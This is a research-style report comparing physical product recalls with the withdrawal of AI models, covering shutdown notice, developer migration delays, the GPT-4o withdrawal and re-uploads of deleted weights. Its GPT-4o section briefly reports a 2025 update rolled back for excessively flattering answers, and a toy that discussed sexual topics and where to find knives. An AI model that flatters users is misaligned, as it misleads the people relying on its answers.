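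These ratios don't show how many owners responded. If 1 percent of owners book a repair after a routine letter (an invented figure), ten times as many is still only 10 percent. Toll authorities also have unusually good contact details, so trust may explain only part of the difference. NHTSA acknowledges that the field lacks research that can show which messages cause owners to act.

Few experiments on direct notice follow people who own a recalled product. An experiment for the European Commission (2021) found that direct contact was the most effective way to get people to look at a recall message and act on it. RetractoBot's randomised trial, by contrast, measured real behaviour and found no effect on citations.

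A company can contact more owners directly if more of them register their purchases. *Trial to increase rates of consumer product registration*, from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, tested messages urging people to register large household appliances. Online registration rose by 6 percentage points among customers of one manufacturer, Beko, although the office warns that the trial had limitations. If every three extra registrations led to one extra repair, as the American car-seat figures suggested, that increase would raise the repair rate by about 2 points.

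The wording of a notice affects whether people take it seriously. In an experiment for the UK government, the word "voluntary" lowered people's sense of danger, which supports the EU's decision to keep it out of recall notices. That experiment measured what people said they would do, while *Vehicle Owners' Corrective Behaviour in American Automobile Recalls* (Bae, 2023) used actual correction rates. It found that owners responded more to riskier defects, particularly when the letter contained alerting words. But manufacturers presumably use such words most for serious defects, so it is hard to separate the effects of the wording and the danger.

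A warning shown when a product is used can reach people whose address the manufacturer doesn't have. Some newer cars show a recall message on the dashboard screen at start-up and repeat it every seven days unless the driver dismisses it. Nearly every driver should see it, but they still have to book the repair. NHTSA gives no repair rates for these messages. The closest figures come from four states that tell owners about open recalls when they register their cars or have them inspected. These states gave notice of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them (about 21 percent) repaired during the programmes. Some of those owners would have had the repair done anyway.

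People who understand the notice are more likely to act if the remedy is more convenient. Only half the people in the Takata monitor's survey were willing to travel up to ten miles for a repair, and 41 percent said a free loan car would make them more likely to go. Some manufacturers now send mechanics to the owner. One told GAO that its mobile team did 31 percent of its monthly repairs, though some of those customers would otherwise have gone to a dealer.

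Owners are also less likely to respond if they have to wait for the remedy. NHTSA found that manufacturers repaired about 67 percent of recalled vehicles when a remedy was available within 60 days, but about 45 percent when it took a year. Some of this gap may come from the Takata recall, which involved both parts shortages and old cars.

A block on supply, like those on co-proxamol and recalled valsartan, doesn't require users to agree. Cars and cots don't run out the way medicines do, so a regulator has to block something else the owner needs. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and manufacturers there completed 99.9 percent of the recall. The United States relied on intensive outreach without blocking registration, and manufacturers there had completed almost 80 percent when GAO reported.

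The registration ban probably explains much of that gap, but the two countries differed in other ways. According to the trade publication Mi3, Australia's regulator had made the recall mandatory and threatened manufacturers with penalties, and 23 car brands ran a joint national advertising campaign. NHTSA also points out that a registration ban most affects people with low incomes, who more often own older cars and may have no other transport.

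### The Galaxy Note7

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note7 phone used nearly all of these mechanisms within five months. The phone went on sale in South Korea on August 19, 2016. By mid-September, Samsung had received 92 reports of overheating batteries in the United States, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, according to Fortune (2016). It formally recalled 1 million phones in the United States with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and offered a replacement or a refund.

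In the first exchange, about 90 percent of owners who turned in their phone chose another Note7, according to Samsung figures reported in *90% of Galaxy Note7 Owners Choosing a New Note7 as a Replacement* (Weiss, 2016). The exchange did not remove the hazard because the replacements had defective batteries too. After further incidents, Samsung expanded the recall in October to cover the replacement phones.

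That month, a Note7 exploded after its owner boarded a Southwest Airlines flight. The Federal Aviation Administration then banned the phone from all US flights, even when switched off, and flight attendants told passengers about the ban before take-off, VentureBeat reports. Owners could now get a refund or exchange the phone for a different model at the shop or network that sold it. Most Americans who traded in their Note7 chose another Samsung phone, according to Android Authority's *Samsung*.

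Samsung then made the remaining phones less useful. In the United States, it first announced an update that would limit the battery to 60 percent charge. On December 9, it announced another that would stop the phones from charging or working as mobile devices. The network operators had to send out this update, and T-Mobile, AT&T and Sprint scheduled it between December 27 and January 8. Samsung had already cut off phones in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to Android Authority. In Europe, it planned to limit the charge to 30 percent.

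| Date | Share of US phones returned | Latest restriction by then |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2016 | About 85% | Flight ban |
| December 9, 2016 | More than 93% | 60% limit on charging |
| January 11, 2017 | More than 96% | Update that stops charging |
| January 24, 2017 | 97% | Update that stops charging |

The 85 percent figure (Weiss (2016), in *Samsung*) predates the American software limits, so refunds, exchanges, publicity and the flight ban must account for it. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Conditions were unusually good for a recall because the phone was expensive, the network operators knew their customers, and owners could go back to a shop for a different phone. In January, the CPSC's chairman contrasted the 97 percent response with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" response to many other recalls (Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*).

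Judging by the return figures, Samsung's update disabling Galaxy Note 7 phones played a small role at most in getting them back, although Mishra (2017), in *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*, thought it had helped. The share of phones not yet returned fell from about 15 to 7 percent in the nearly five weeks between early November and December 9. It then fell from 7 to 3 percent in the six and a half weeks after Samsung announced the update. Returns didn't speed up, but the remaining owners were probably the most reluctant and might have stopped returning phones without the update. Even if the announcement prompted every later return, it raised the share returned by only about four percentage points.

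In December, South Korean owners had returned about 80 percent of phones, compared with more than 90 percent in North America and Europe, SamMobile (2016) reports. Samsung had not yet imposed the tougher software limits in South Korea. But Americans had already returned 85 percent of their phones before their first software limit, so some of the difference must have another cause.

Return rates also don't measure the main effect of disabling a phone, which is that people stop using it. A phone that can't charge and sits in a drawer still counts as unreturned. The update probably ended most of the remaining use on the networks that sent it.

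### Car repairs in the workshop and over the air

A manufacturer can sometimes repair a recalled car by sending it new software wirelessly. GAO reports that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do very little.

The rate for recalls in general is much lower. According to NHTSA, manufacturers had repaired about 61 percent of vehicles recalled from 2010 to 2022 by the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available. Among recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84 percent when the oldest vehicle in the recall was at most three years old, and 34 percent when it was at least ten. NHTSA excludes vehicles that manufacturers report as scrapped, stolen or exported, so these rates look better than the CPSC's correction rates, which count discarded products as uncorrected.

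Tesla's recalls allow a rough comparison between software fixes and workshop repairs within one company. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 covers recalls that had reached their eighth quarterly report. The list doesn't record the type of repair, but Tesla used software fixes for its five largest recalls on the list, while three smaller ones required a workshop visit.

| Tesla recalls on the 2025 list | Vehicles | Range of completion rates | Combined rate |
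|---|---|---|---|
| Five software repairs | 1,865,172 | 96.5% to 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Three workshop repairs | 20,676 | 74.3% to 88.7% | 85.3% |

About 15 percent of cars in the workshop recalls remained unrepaired, roughly ten times the 1.4 percent in the software recalls. The workshop figure comes from only three small recalls, which makes the comparison weak, but their combined repair rate of about 85 percent is close to the 84 percent that NHTSA found for newer cars in general.

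NHTSA advises against comparing recalls, partly because parts shortages delay some repairs. That warning is fair for judging manufacturers, but it matters less for comparing repair methods, because one advantage of a software repair is that it needs no parts.

A manufacturer can also repair a product remotely without the owner's knowledge, as Tesla did with its 2021 Autopilot update. The model of reach, attention and action doesn't apply to that update, because it didn't depend on owners choosing to act.

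Software can't replace a cracked part, and many older cars, which have the lowest completion rates, can't receive over-the-air repairs. Even so, these repairs are already common among some large recalls. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) found that 38 percent of the recalls in its set, covering 82 percent of the vehicles, were eligible for them. Five recalls in the set were repeats of earlier ones, which the site takes as a sign that some software fixes had failed. Even a 99 percent completion rate does little good if the update doesn't remove the defect.

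### When the replacement is worse

How much good a withdrawal does depends on what people use afterwards:

net benefit = use removed × (hazard of the old thing − hazard of what replaces it)

Both hazards must refer to the same kind of harm and the same amount of use. The replacement hazard is the average hazard of everything former users do instead, including going without.

Britain's withdrawal of co-proxamol fits the formula well. The projections from before the withdrawal imply about 33 suicides per million co-proxamol prescriptions and 4 per million prescriptions for the other painkillers. The withdrawal removed about 0.536 million co-proxamol prescriptions a quarter. If patients replaced each one with a prescription for another painkiller, the expected benefit is:

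0.536 × (33 − 4) ≈ 16 fewer suicides a quarter

The researchers' estimates of actual deaths, 21 fewer with co-proxamol and four more with other painkillers, give a net reduction of 17.

Samsung's first exchange did much less good. If the replacement batteries were as dangerous as the originals, the exchange made only 10 percent of owners safer, because the other 90 percent took another Note7. Samsung could still count every exchanged phone as a success.

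A withdrawal does harm when what replaces the product is more dangerous than the product itself. In December 2016 Verizon, the largest American network operator, said it would not send out the update that disabled the Note7. It said the update would leave customers with no other phone unable to call for help in an emergency (Fortune, 2016).

There seems to be no measurement of that risk, but an example shows how it could outweigh the danger from the battery. Samsung had received 26 reports of burns from about 1 million American phones in roughly the first month. Suppose that 5 percent of owners had no other phone, and that one in 1,000 of those owners came to serious harm each month because they couldn't call for help. (Both figures are invented.) That makes 50 people harmed per million phones, so disabling a million phones for a month gives:

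1 × (26 − 50) = −24

Disabling the phones would harm 24 more people than leaving them working. This estimate treats a burn and a failed emergency call as equally serious, and leaves out fires that hurt other people. The danger from having no phone would also end when the owner bought another one, while the battery would stay dangerous for as long as the owner used it. If Verizon had given these customers a basic phone before disabling the old one, the danger from having no phone would have been close to zero, and the update would have prevented about 26 burns a month.

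## What happens when a company shuts down a hosted AI model?

When a company shuts down a hosted model, all use of it on the company's standard service ends at once. Few recalls of physical products come close to that. But many developers aren't ready. In the largest study of shutdowns, an estimated 82 percent of the code changes that replaced a closed model came after the shutdown date. People who chat with a model directly may object to losing it, and in one case their protests brought a model back.

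### How much notice providers give

OpenAI and Anthropic promise minimum notice periods. Google has often published only the earliest date on which it might close a model.

| Provider | Stated notice | How customers find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Email to active users, a web page, and a shutdown date that programs can read |
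| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Email to active users of its own API, and a web page |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; an "earliest" shutdown date for many generally available models | Release notes and a web page |

Companies don't always give the notice these policies promise. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models. OpenAI's deprecations page gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

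In 2025, Anthropic sometimes gave about six months' notice before shutting down a model, as it did for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. In 2026, it announced every shutdown 60 to 62 days ahead. It also gives a date for each current model before which it won't retire that model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, so customers can judge how long a model will last before building on it.

Google has changed its shutdown dates the most. In December 2025, it listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By August 2026, it had removed those dates and said it had not announced any, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. In September, it said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On November 2, it deprecated Pro and Flash, and on December 1 it began sending requests for them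 to other models. A developer who relied on the September statement had four weeks to prepare.

A company can withdraw a hosted model soon after releasing it, with little notice. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, 2026. On December 1, it announced that it would redirect requests for Argon to another model from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than the two weeks it promises for previews.

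Even careful readers can be unsure which shutdown date applies to them. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer pointed out that one Google page gave no shutdown date for the model while another gave October 20, 2026. The pages described different Google platforms. The customer had a specially trained version of the model and needed to know whether it would stop working in October.

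### What a program receives after the shutdown

A request for a retired model fails on Anthropic's own API, but Google now often sends requests for its retired models to a newer one. Since December 1, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it bills them at the newer model's rates.

Redirecting requests to a successor model ends use of the old model as completely as returning an error does, and it keeps more applications running. If the old model were hazardous and its successor safe, redirection would work much like Tesla's software repairs.

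However, a redirected program may still fail, because the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejects some settings that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. If the program keeps working, its developer may not realise that the answers now come from a model they have never tested. This matters little for a recipe program but could matter a great deal for one that extracts drug doses from medical notes.

Outsiders also have trouble checking which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine providers and found that only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat through several versions of its model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents. Customers would therefore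 mostly have to trust a provider's claim that it had withdrawn a hazardous version.

### How late do developers change their code?

In GitHub searches covering 2024 to September 2026, Kim found 22,555 possible migrations in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 appeared to move away from a model on the providers' official shutdown lists, and 3,933 of those concerned models or endpoints that had already closed.

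Two researchers independently read a sample of 300 changes and agreed that only 62 percent were migrations. The others included edits to lists of models and changes that only mentioned an old model's name. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, which made developers look more punctual than they were. After Kim corrected for this, the estimated share of late migrations rose from 72 to 82 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 79 to 84).

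The typical change came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late changes, 9 percent came within a week, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. Such long delays suggest that many of these applications were little used.

Besides the 40 percent of genuine late migrations that were repairs to working software, 45 percent were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 percent tidied up lists of models. If 82 percent of migrations were late, about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs made after a shutdown:

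0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33

The true share could be higher than 82 percent, because developers don't always describe what went wrong. But Kim could find a migration only if its description named the old model, so the data omit a developer who switched early and wrote "update model". Early movers may well have had less reason to name the old model, since nothing had failed yet, and in that case 82 percent is too high. The data also leave out private code, which includes most commercial software.

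Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones, and experience didn't help much either. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two shutdowns. The share of their migrations that were late was 73 percent at the first shutdown and the same at later ones, though their median response time fell from 45 days to 22.

Kim's count gives little indication of how many customers had already left a model before its provider announced a shutdown. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within about 12 weeks of its launch period. Providers announced a retirement after a median of 11 months, when the model had about a fortieth of its peak share.

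A model's share could fall this far without 39 out of 40 customers leaving, because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. A model could lose nearly all of its share while its own sales hardly changed. Among leading models still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8 percent lower. A model with a tiny market share can therefore still have many users when the company shuts it down.

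### Does longer notice help?

Kim found far fewer late migrations after one year's notice than after about 60 days' notice. The table gives the uncorrected shares for shutdowns with notice periods of about 60 days, six months and one year.

| Model or endpoint | Notice in days | Changes found | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
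| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late migration change with the length of notice. The odds are the number of late migrations divided by the number made on time. The regression gave a coefficient of −1.36 on the natural logarithm of the notice in days, so tripling the notice multiplies the odds by:

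3^(−1.36) ≈ 0.22

That cuts the odds of a late migration by about 78 percent, but the share of late migrations falls by less. If 90 percent of migrations were late, the odds would fall from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and 67 percent would still be late.

The individual shutdowns don't fit this estimate well. The pooled figures are about 85 percent late for the four Claude models in the table and about 81 percent for the four OpenAI shutdowns, which had roughly three times as much notice. The odds of being late are therefore only about a quarter lower with the longer notice. Results for shutdowns with six months' notice also vary widely, from 59 to 97 percent late. The strong effect in the regression thus depends heavily on the Assistants API.

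The Assistants API was unusual because it was an OpenAI service for building AI assistants rather than a model. To replace it, developers had to rewrite code instead of just changing a model name. They may have planned ahead because the job was large, regardless of how much notice they had. The regression is also less precise than it appears because its thousands of code changes come from only 13 shutdowns. When Kim compared the shutdowns themselves, those with longer notice had fewer late migrations, but the correlation was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.06).

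Part of the contrast comes from the way the study counts. It includes changes from 30 days before the announcement, or at most a year before the shutdown, until 180 days after the shutdown. Suppose developers left every old model at a steady rate and never read a notice. With 60 days' notice, the study would cover 90 days before the shutdown and 180 days after it, and would count two thirds of the changes as late:

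180 / (90 + 180) ≈ 0.67

The Assistants API closed on August 26, 2026, and Kim's searches ended in September. They therefore cover a year before the shutdown but only about a month after it:

30 / (365 + 30) ≈ 0.08

The same behaviour would produce 67 percent late migrations in one case and 8 percent in the other. Kim acknowledges that too little time has passed since recent shutdowns for all the late changes to appear, but this problem is especially severe for the Assistants API.

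A sudden burst of changes after a shutdown is better evidence, because a steady drift away from old models can't produce one. In the week after each of three Claude shutdowns (3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku and Opus 4.1), developers made 25 times as many changes as in a typical week of the previous two months. In the week after the Assistants API closed, developers made only 2.1 times as many. So 60 days' notice was evidently too short for many developers, and a year was probably enough for most. The data provide little evidence that six months works much better than two.

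### Errors that users never see

If a developer misses a shutdown, an error should alert them, but some programs hide it. Researchers who checked Kim's sample found this in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8 percent. Instead of the error, the programs showed an apology, an empty result or made-up demonstration data. For example, one application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

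In these cases, the withdrawal worked, since nobody was using the old model. But people using the application could keep trusting its answers without knowing that no model had produced them.

Most migrations were easy. Applications that only sent text to a model needed a median of six added lines across two files. Applications that used a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, needed a median of 693 added lines because that extra training worked only with the retired model.

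In 94 percent of the migrations, developers had to edit the program's source code, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. If they had kept the name in a settings file, most could have switched models by changing one line. A few programs sent their requests through software that makes it easier to change models, but about 70 percent of their migrations were late too.

Since the typical repair was small, the main obstacle was probably that developers didn't notice the shutdown was coming. Providers email the account that uses a model, but that account may belong to a contractor who has moved on. Several developers in the study learned of a shutdown from the error it caused. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses so that it reaches the running program. OpenAI already includes shutdown dates in its list of models, but a program reads them only if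 its developer has written code to check.

Few developers changed providers, as one would expect in routine shutdowns. Of 2,236 migrations in which developers named the new model, 8 percent were to a different company, and another 16 percent added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely than others to leave their provider.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

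Chatbot users don't have code to change, but they may have grown used to a particular model. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI withdrew it in stages.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the updated model gave excessively flattering answers. OpenAI replaced that version under the same name, so users didn't have to do anything. Unlike most AI withdrawals, this one was a response to how the model behaved.

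OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back in response to protests. OpenAI later said that some people had needed more time to move their existing uses to another model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. But people who selected GPT-4o no longer always got it. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. A provider can therefore withdraw a model from some kinds of conversation while leaving it available for others.

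On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later. It gave low use as the reason, but it had also said that GPT-5 produced less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than GPT-4o, which is closer to a safety argument.

Developers could use GPT-4o for longer, as the dates from OpenAI and Wu show.

| Where GPT-4o was available | Notice | Shutdown |
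|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

The alias chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu reports that it never released one. After OpenAI shut down the alias, developers could still use older GPT-4o snapshots, but not the version that ChatGPT users had been trying to save. By then, many development teams had already begun testing GPT-5.1 as a replacement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

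To find out why people objected, Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. In about 40 percent of the posts with enough text to classify, users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
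| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared working history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The shares describe a committed group rather than GPT-4o's users in general, because only 6,270 accounts wrote the posts, an average of ten each, and people content with the new model had no reason to use the hashtag.

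Still, the posts suggest that newer models are not always acceptable substitutes. Only 2 percent of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. For someone who valued the relationship, a model that writes better code is not a replacement. If emotional reliance is itself the hazard, the people most at risk will probably resist the withdrawal most, and the protests of August 2025 showed that a company may give in.

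Providers can give users some help with moving to a new model. Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its upcoming retirement. The model's answers included a request for more support for people who valued particular models, and Anthropic then published a trial support page for users changing models. It is unclear whether the page helped anyone.

### Cutting off one customer

A provider can also withdraw a model from a single customer. In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy using GPT-4o, had discussed sexual topics with testers and explained where to find knives and matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear but later put it back on the market.

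The danger came largely from putting a general-purpose model in a toy for small children, so suspending FoloToy's account was a better response than shutting down GPT-4o for everyone. It addressed that use without affecting other customers. The suspension could also affect teddy bears already in people's homes, since a toy that depends on a hosted model can't hold a conversation without it.

However, a suspended company can switch its product to another provider's model, or to an open-weight model that it runs itself. The provider also can't warn the families who own the toy, because it doesn't know who they are. So protecting children who already had the bear still depended on FoloToy, much as an ordinary recall depends on the manufacturer.

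### Research that nobody can repeat

Scientific papers about retired models keep appearing after the shutdown, which can look like continued use. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the summaries of biomedical papers for research that had used a specific language model. They found 898 mentions of models that had since been retired on a known date, and 256 of these (28.5 percent) were in papers published after the retirement.

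Papers that used a hosted model but came out after its retirement almost certainly report work done while it was still available. Peer review and publication take months, so a model can disappear between the experiment and the article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was available for only about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. A similar delay produces some citations of retracted papers, but the papers that used retired models only report use that has already ended.

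The 28.5 percent figure also depends heavily on which models have closed so far. The 256 mentions make up only 2.9 percent of all 8,931 in the study. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, after the study's searches. Those four models account for 3,920 papers, none of which appeared after the shutdown. If they are added to the retired group, the share falls to about 5 percent, leaving aside any papers published since:

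256 / (898 + 3,920) ≈ 0.05

A shutdown does prevent anyone from repeating an experiment that used the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34 percent had used at least one that was no longer available by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model they had used was unavailable.

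Poor record-keeping makes this worse. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models included an exact snapshot. If a paper lists only "GPT-4", other researchers may not know which version to look for, even while some versions are still running.

Eventually, nobody will be able to repeat the analyses of #keep4o posts and biomedical papers exactly, because both relied on hosted models that will be shut down. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, and Wolfrath and colleagues used a snapshot of GPT-4o to identify models in the papers. OpenAI plans to shut down both on January 14, 2027, but Wolfrath and colleagues used the snapshot through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which may keep it running on a different timetable.

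A provider can end public access to a model without deleting its weights. Anthropic lists the loss to researchers among the disadvantages of retiring models. It has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make them publicly available again one day. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, and storing a copy of the weights alongside the paper. However, open-weight models are hard to withdraw because copies of them persist.

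## Can published model weights and datasets be taken back?

Published model weights and datasets can't be fully taken back once other people have copies. A publisher can delete the files from the site that hosts them, but this only removes the official download, and anyone who has saved the files can post them again. Deletion can still deter people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. How much harm it prevents depends largely on how easily those people can find something similar.

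### What deletion leaves behind

A model can outlast its official download page in several forms.

| What remains | Why deletion doesn't end it | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on people's own computers | The model runs without contacting the publisher | The computer's owner |
| Re-uploads | Anyone with the file can post it, under any name | The site that hosts the copy |
| Compressed versions | They are separate files, which store the weights less precisely so that cheaper computers can run the model | The site that hosts them |
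| Fine-tuned descendants | Further training has produced new weights | The site that hosts them, or the developer who made them |
| Services that run the model | The company behind the service has its own copy | That company |

A hosting site can find exact copies of a deleted file fairly easily by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but altering even one weight does, so this check misses compressed and fine-tuned versions.

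Publishers sometimes remove only one way of accessing a model. In November 2025, a US senator complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had produced a fabricated accusation against her. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Gemma remained available elsewhere, and people who had downloaded the weights could still run them. Removing a model from one website may be reasonable if the problem is people asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, but it would do little about a model whose weights were themselves dangerous.

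### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models that they ranked among the best open ones. They deleted the weights a few hours later. The WizardLM team told a user that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before any release. The team promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again.

By then, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

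The team had released two of the models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, so the people who re-uploaded them had permission to do so.

A third model, WizardLM-2 70B, was due a few days later. Nearly a year on, the team's Hugging Face page showed posts about its later research but no announcement of the 70B model or the promised re-release. Microsoft could withhold the 70B model by not publishing it, but it had lost control of the other two within hours of putting them online.

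The case provides little evidence about harm, because nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous. Microsoft withdrew it because it didn't know how hazardous the model was. Much better open-weight models have appeared since 2024, so most people now have little reason to seek out a copy.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Many of these are small add-on files called LoRAs, which adapt a general image model to produce a particular style or person. In May 2025, Civitai said it would ban models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes the site as a critical resource for people making sexual images of others without their consent.

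Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users had already begun saving models when the site hinted at a policy change, and they sped up after the announcement. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000. On these figures, roughly a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months:

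5,000 / 50,000 = 0.10

More of them surely survived, since users were still uploading and many had private copies. But a model on a stranger's hard disk is much harder to get than one on a public website.

Advance notice that a downloadable model will be removed therefore gives people time to copy it, as it did here, whereas notice that a hosted model will shut down gives developers time to stop using it.

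The archivists also hid their uploads by giving the files names such as "Test model", so a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name found nothing. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its name, old address or hash, and linked to the copies. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same hashes to find the copies.

Hugging Face's response was slow and partial. Its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, yet the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer then sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By July 24, Hugging Face had removed some of them but had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of the material.

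A spokesperson asked people to report content that broke the rules. Relying on reports is a poor way to find files with disguised names, because a woman whose likeness someone has copied has no practical way to discover them.

Hugging Face has since taken down individual models. But Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) found that after the platform removed one modified model marketed for cyberattacks, similar ones stayed available, some from the same developer.

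### Deleted models that people still share

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on what happens to deleted models. For 41 days in early 2026, the researchers followed a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of real people. They collected links to 1,451 working models whose publishers described them as sexual. Of these, 864 were LoRAs made to imitate a particular person, nearly always a famous woman.

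Of the links, 98.7 percent led to a single archive site, which keeps models that other sites have removed. Civitai or Hugging Face had deleted 63 percent of the models at least once, but people could still download them.

Cui and colleagues counted only links that worked, mostly on a site that exists to preserve deleted files, so the 63 percent figure doesn't measure how many deleted models survive. A model that vanished completely could not appear in their data. To estimate the survival rate, someone would have to start with a list of deletions, such as the one from Zurich, and search for copies of each model.

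### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Researchers have followed withdrawn datasets for longer than withdrawn models. Two well-known examples are MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's large collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, videos that researchers recorded on Duke University's campus to develop software for tracking people across cameras. Both went offline in 2019 after critics objected to how their creators had collected the data and how others were using it.

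Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked for surviving copies and read roughly a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives to see which had used the data.

| What Peng and colleagues found | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None |
| Derived datasets still available with the original images | 5 | 2 |
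| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |

If the samples were representative, the full counts for 2020 would be about five times as large, or 270 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 365 for DukeMTMC. These counts are probably still too low, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative. But some of the papers must describe work that began before the datasets disappeared.

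DukeMTMC is the more discouraging case because researchers kept using derived versions even though the original files seem to have vanished. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team counted 135 papers that used the data after its removal. At least 116 of them (86 percent) relied on derived datasets. One popular version, which contained cropped images of individual people, was still free to download.

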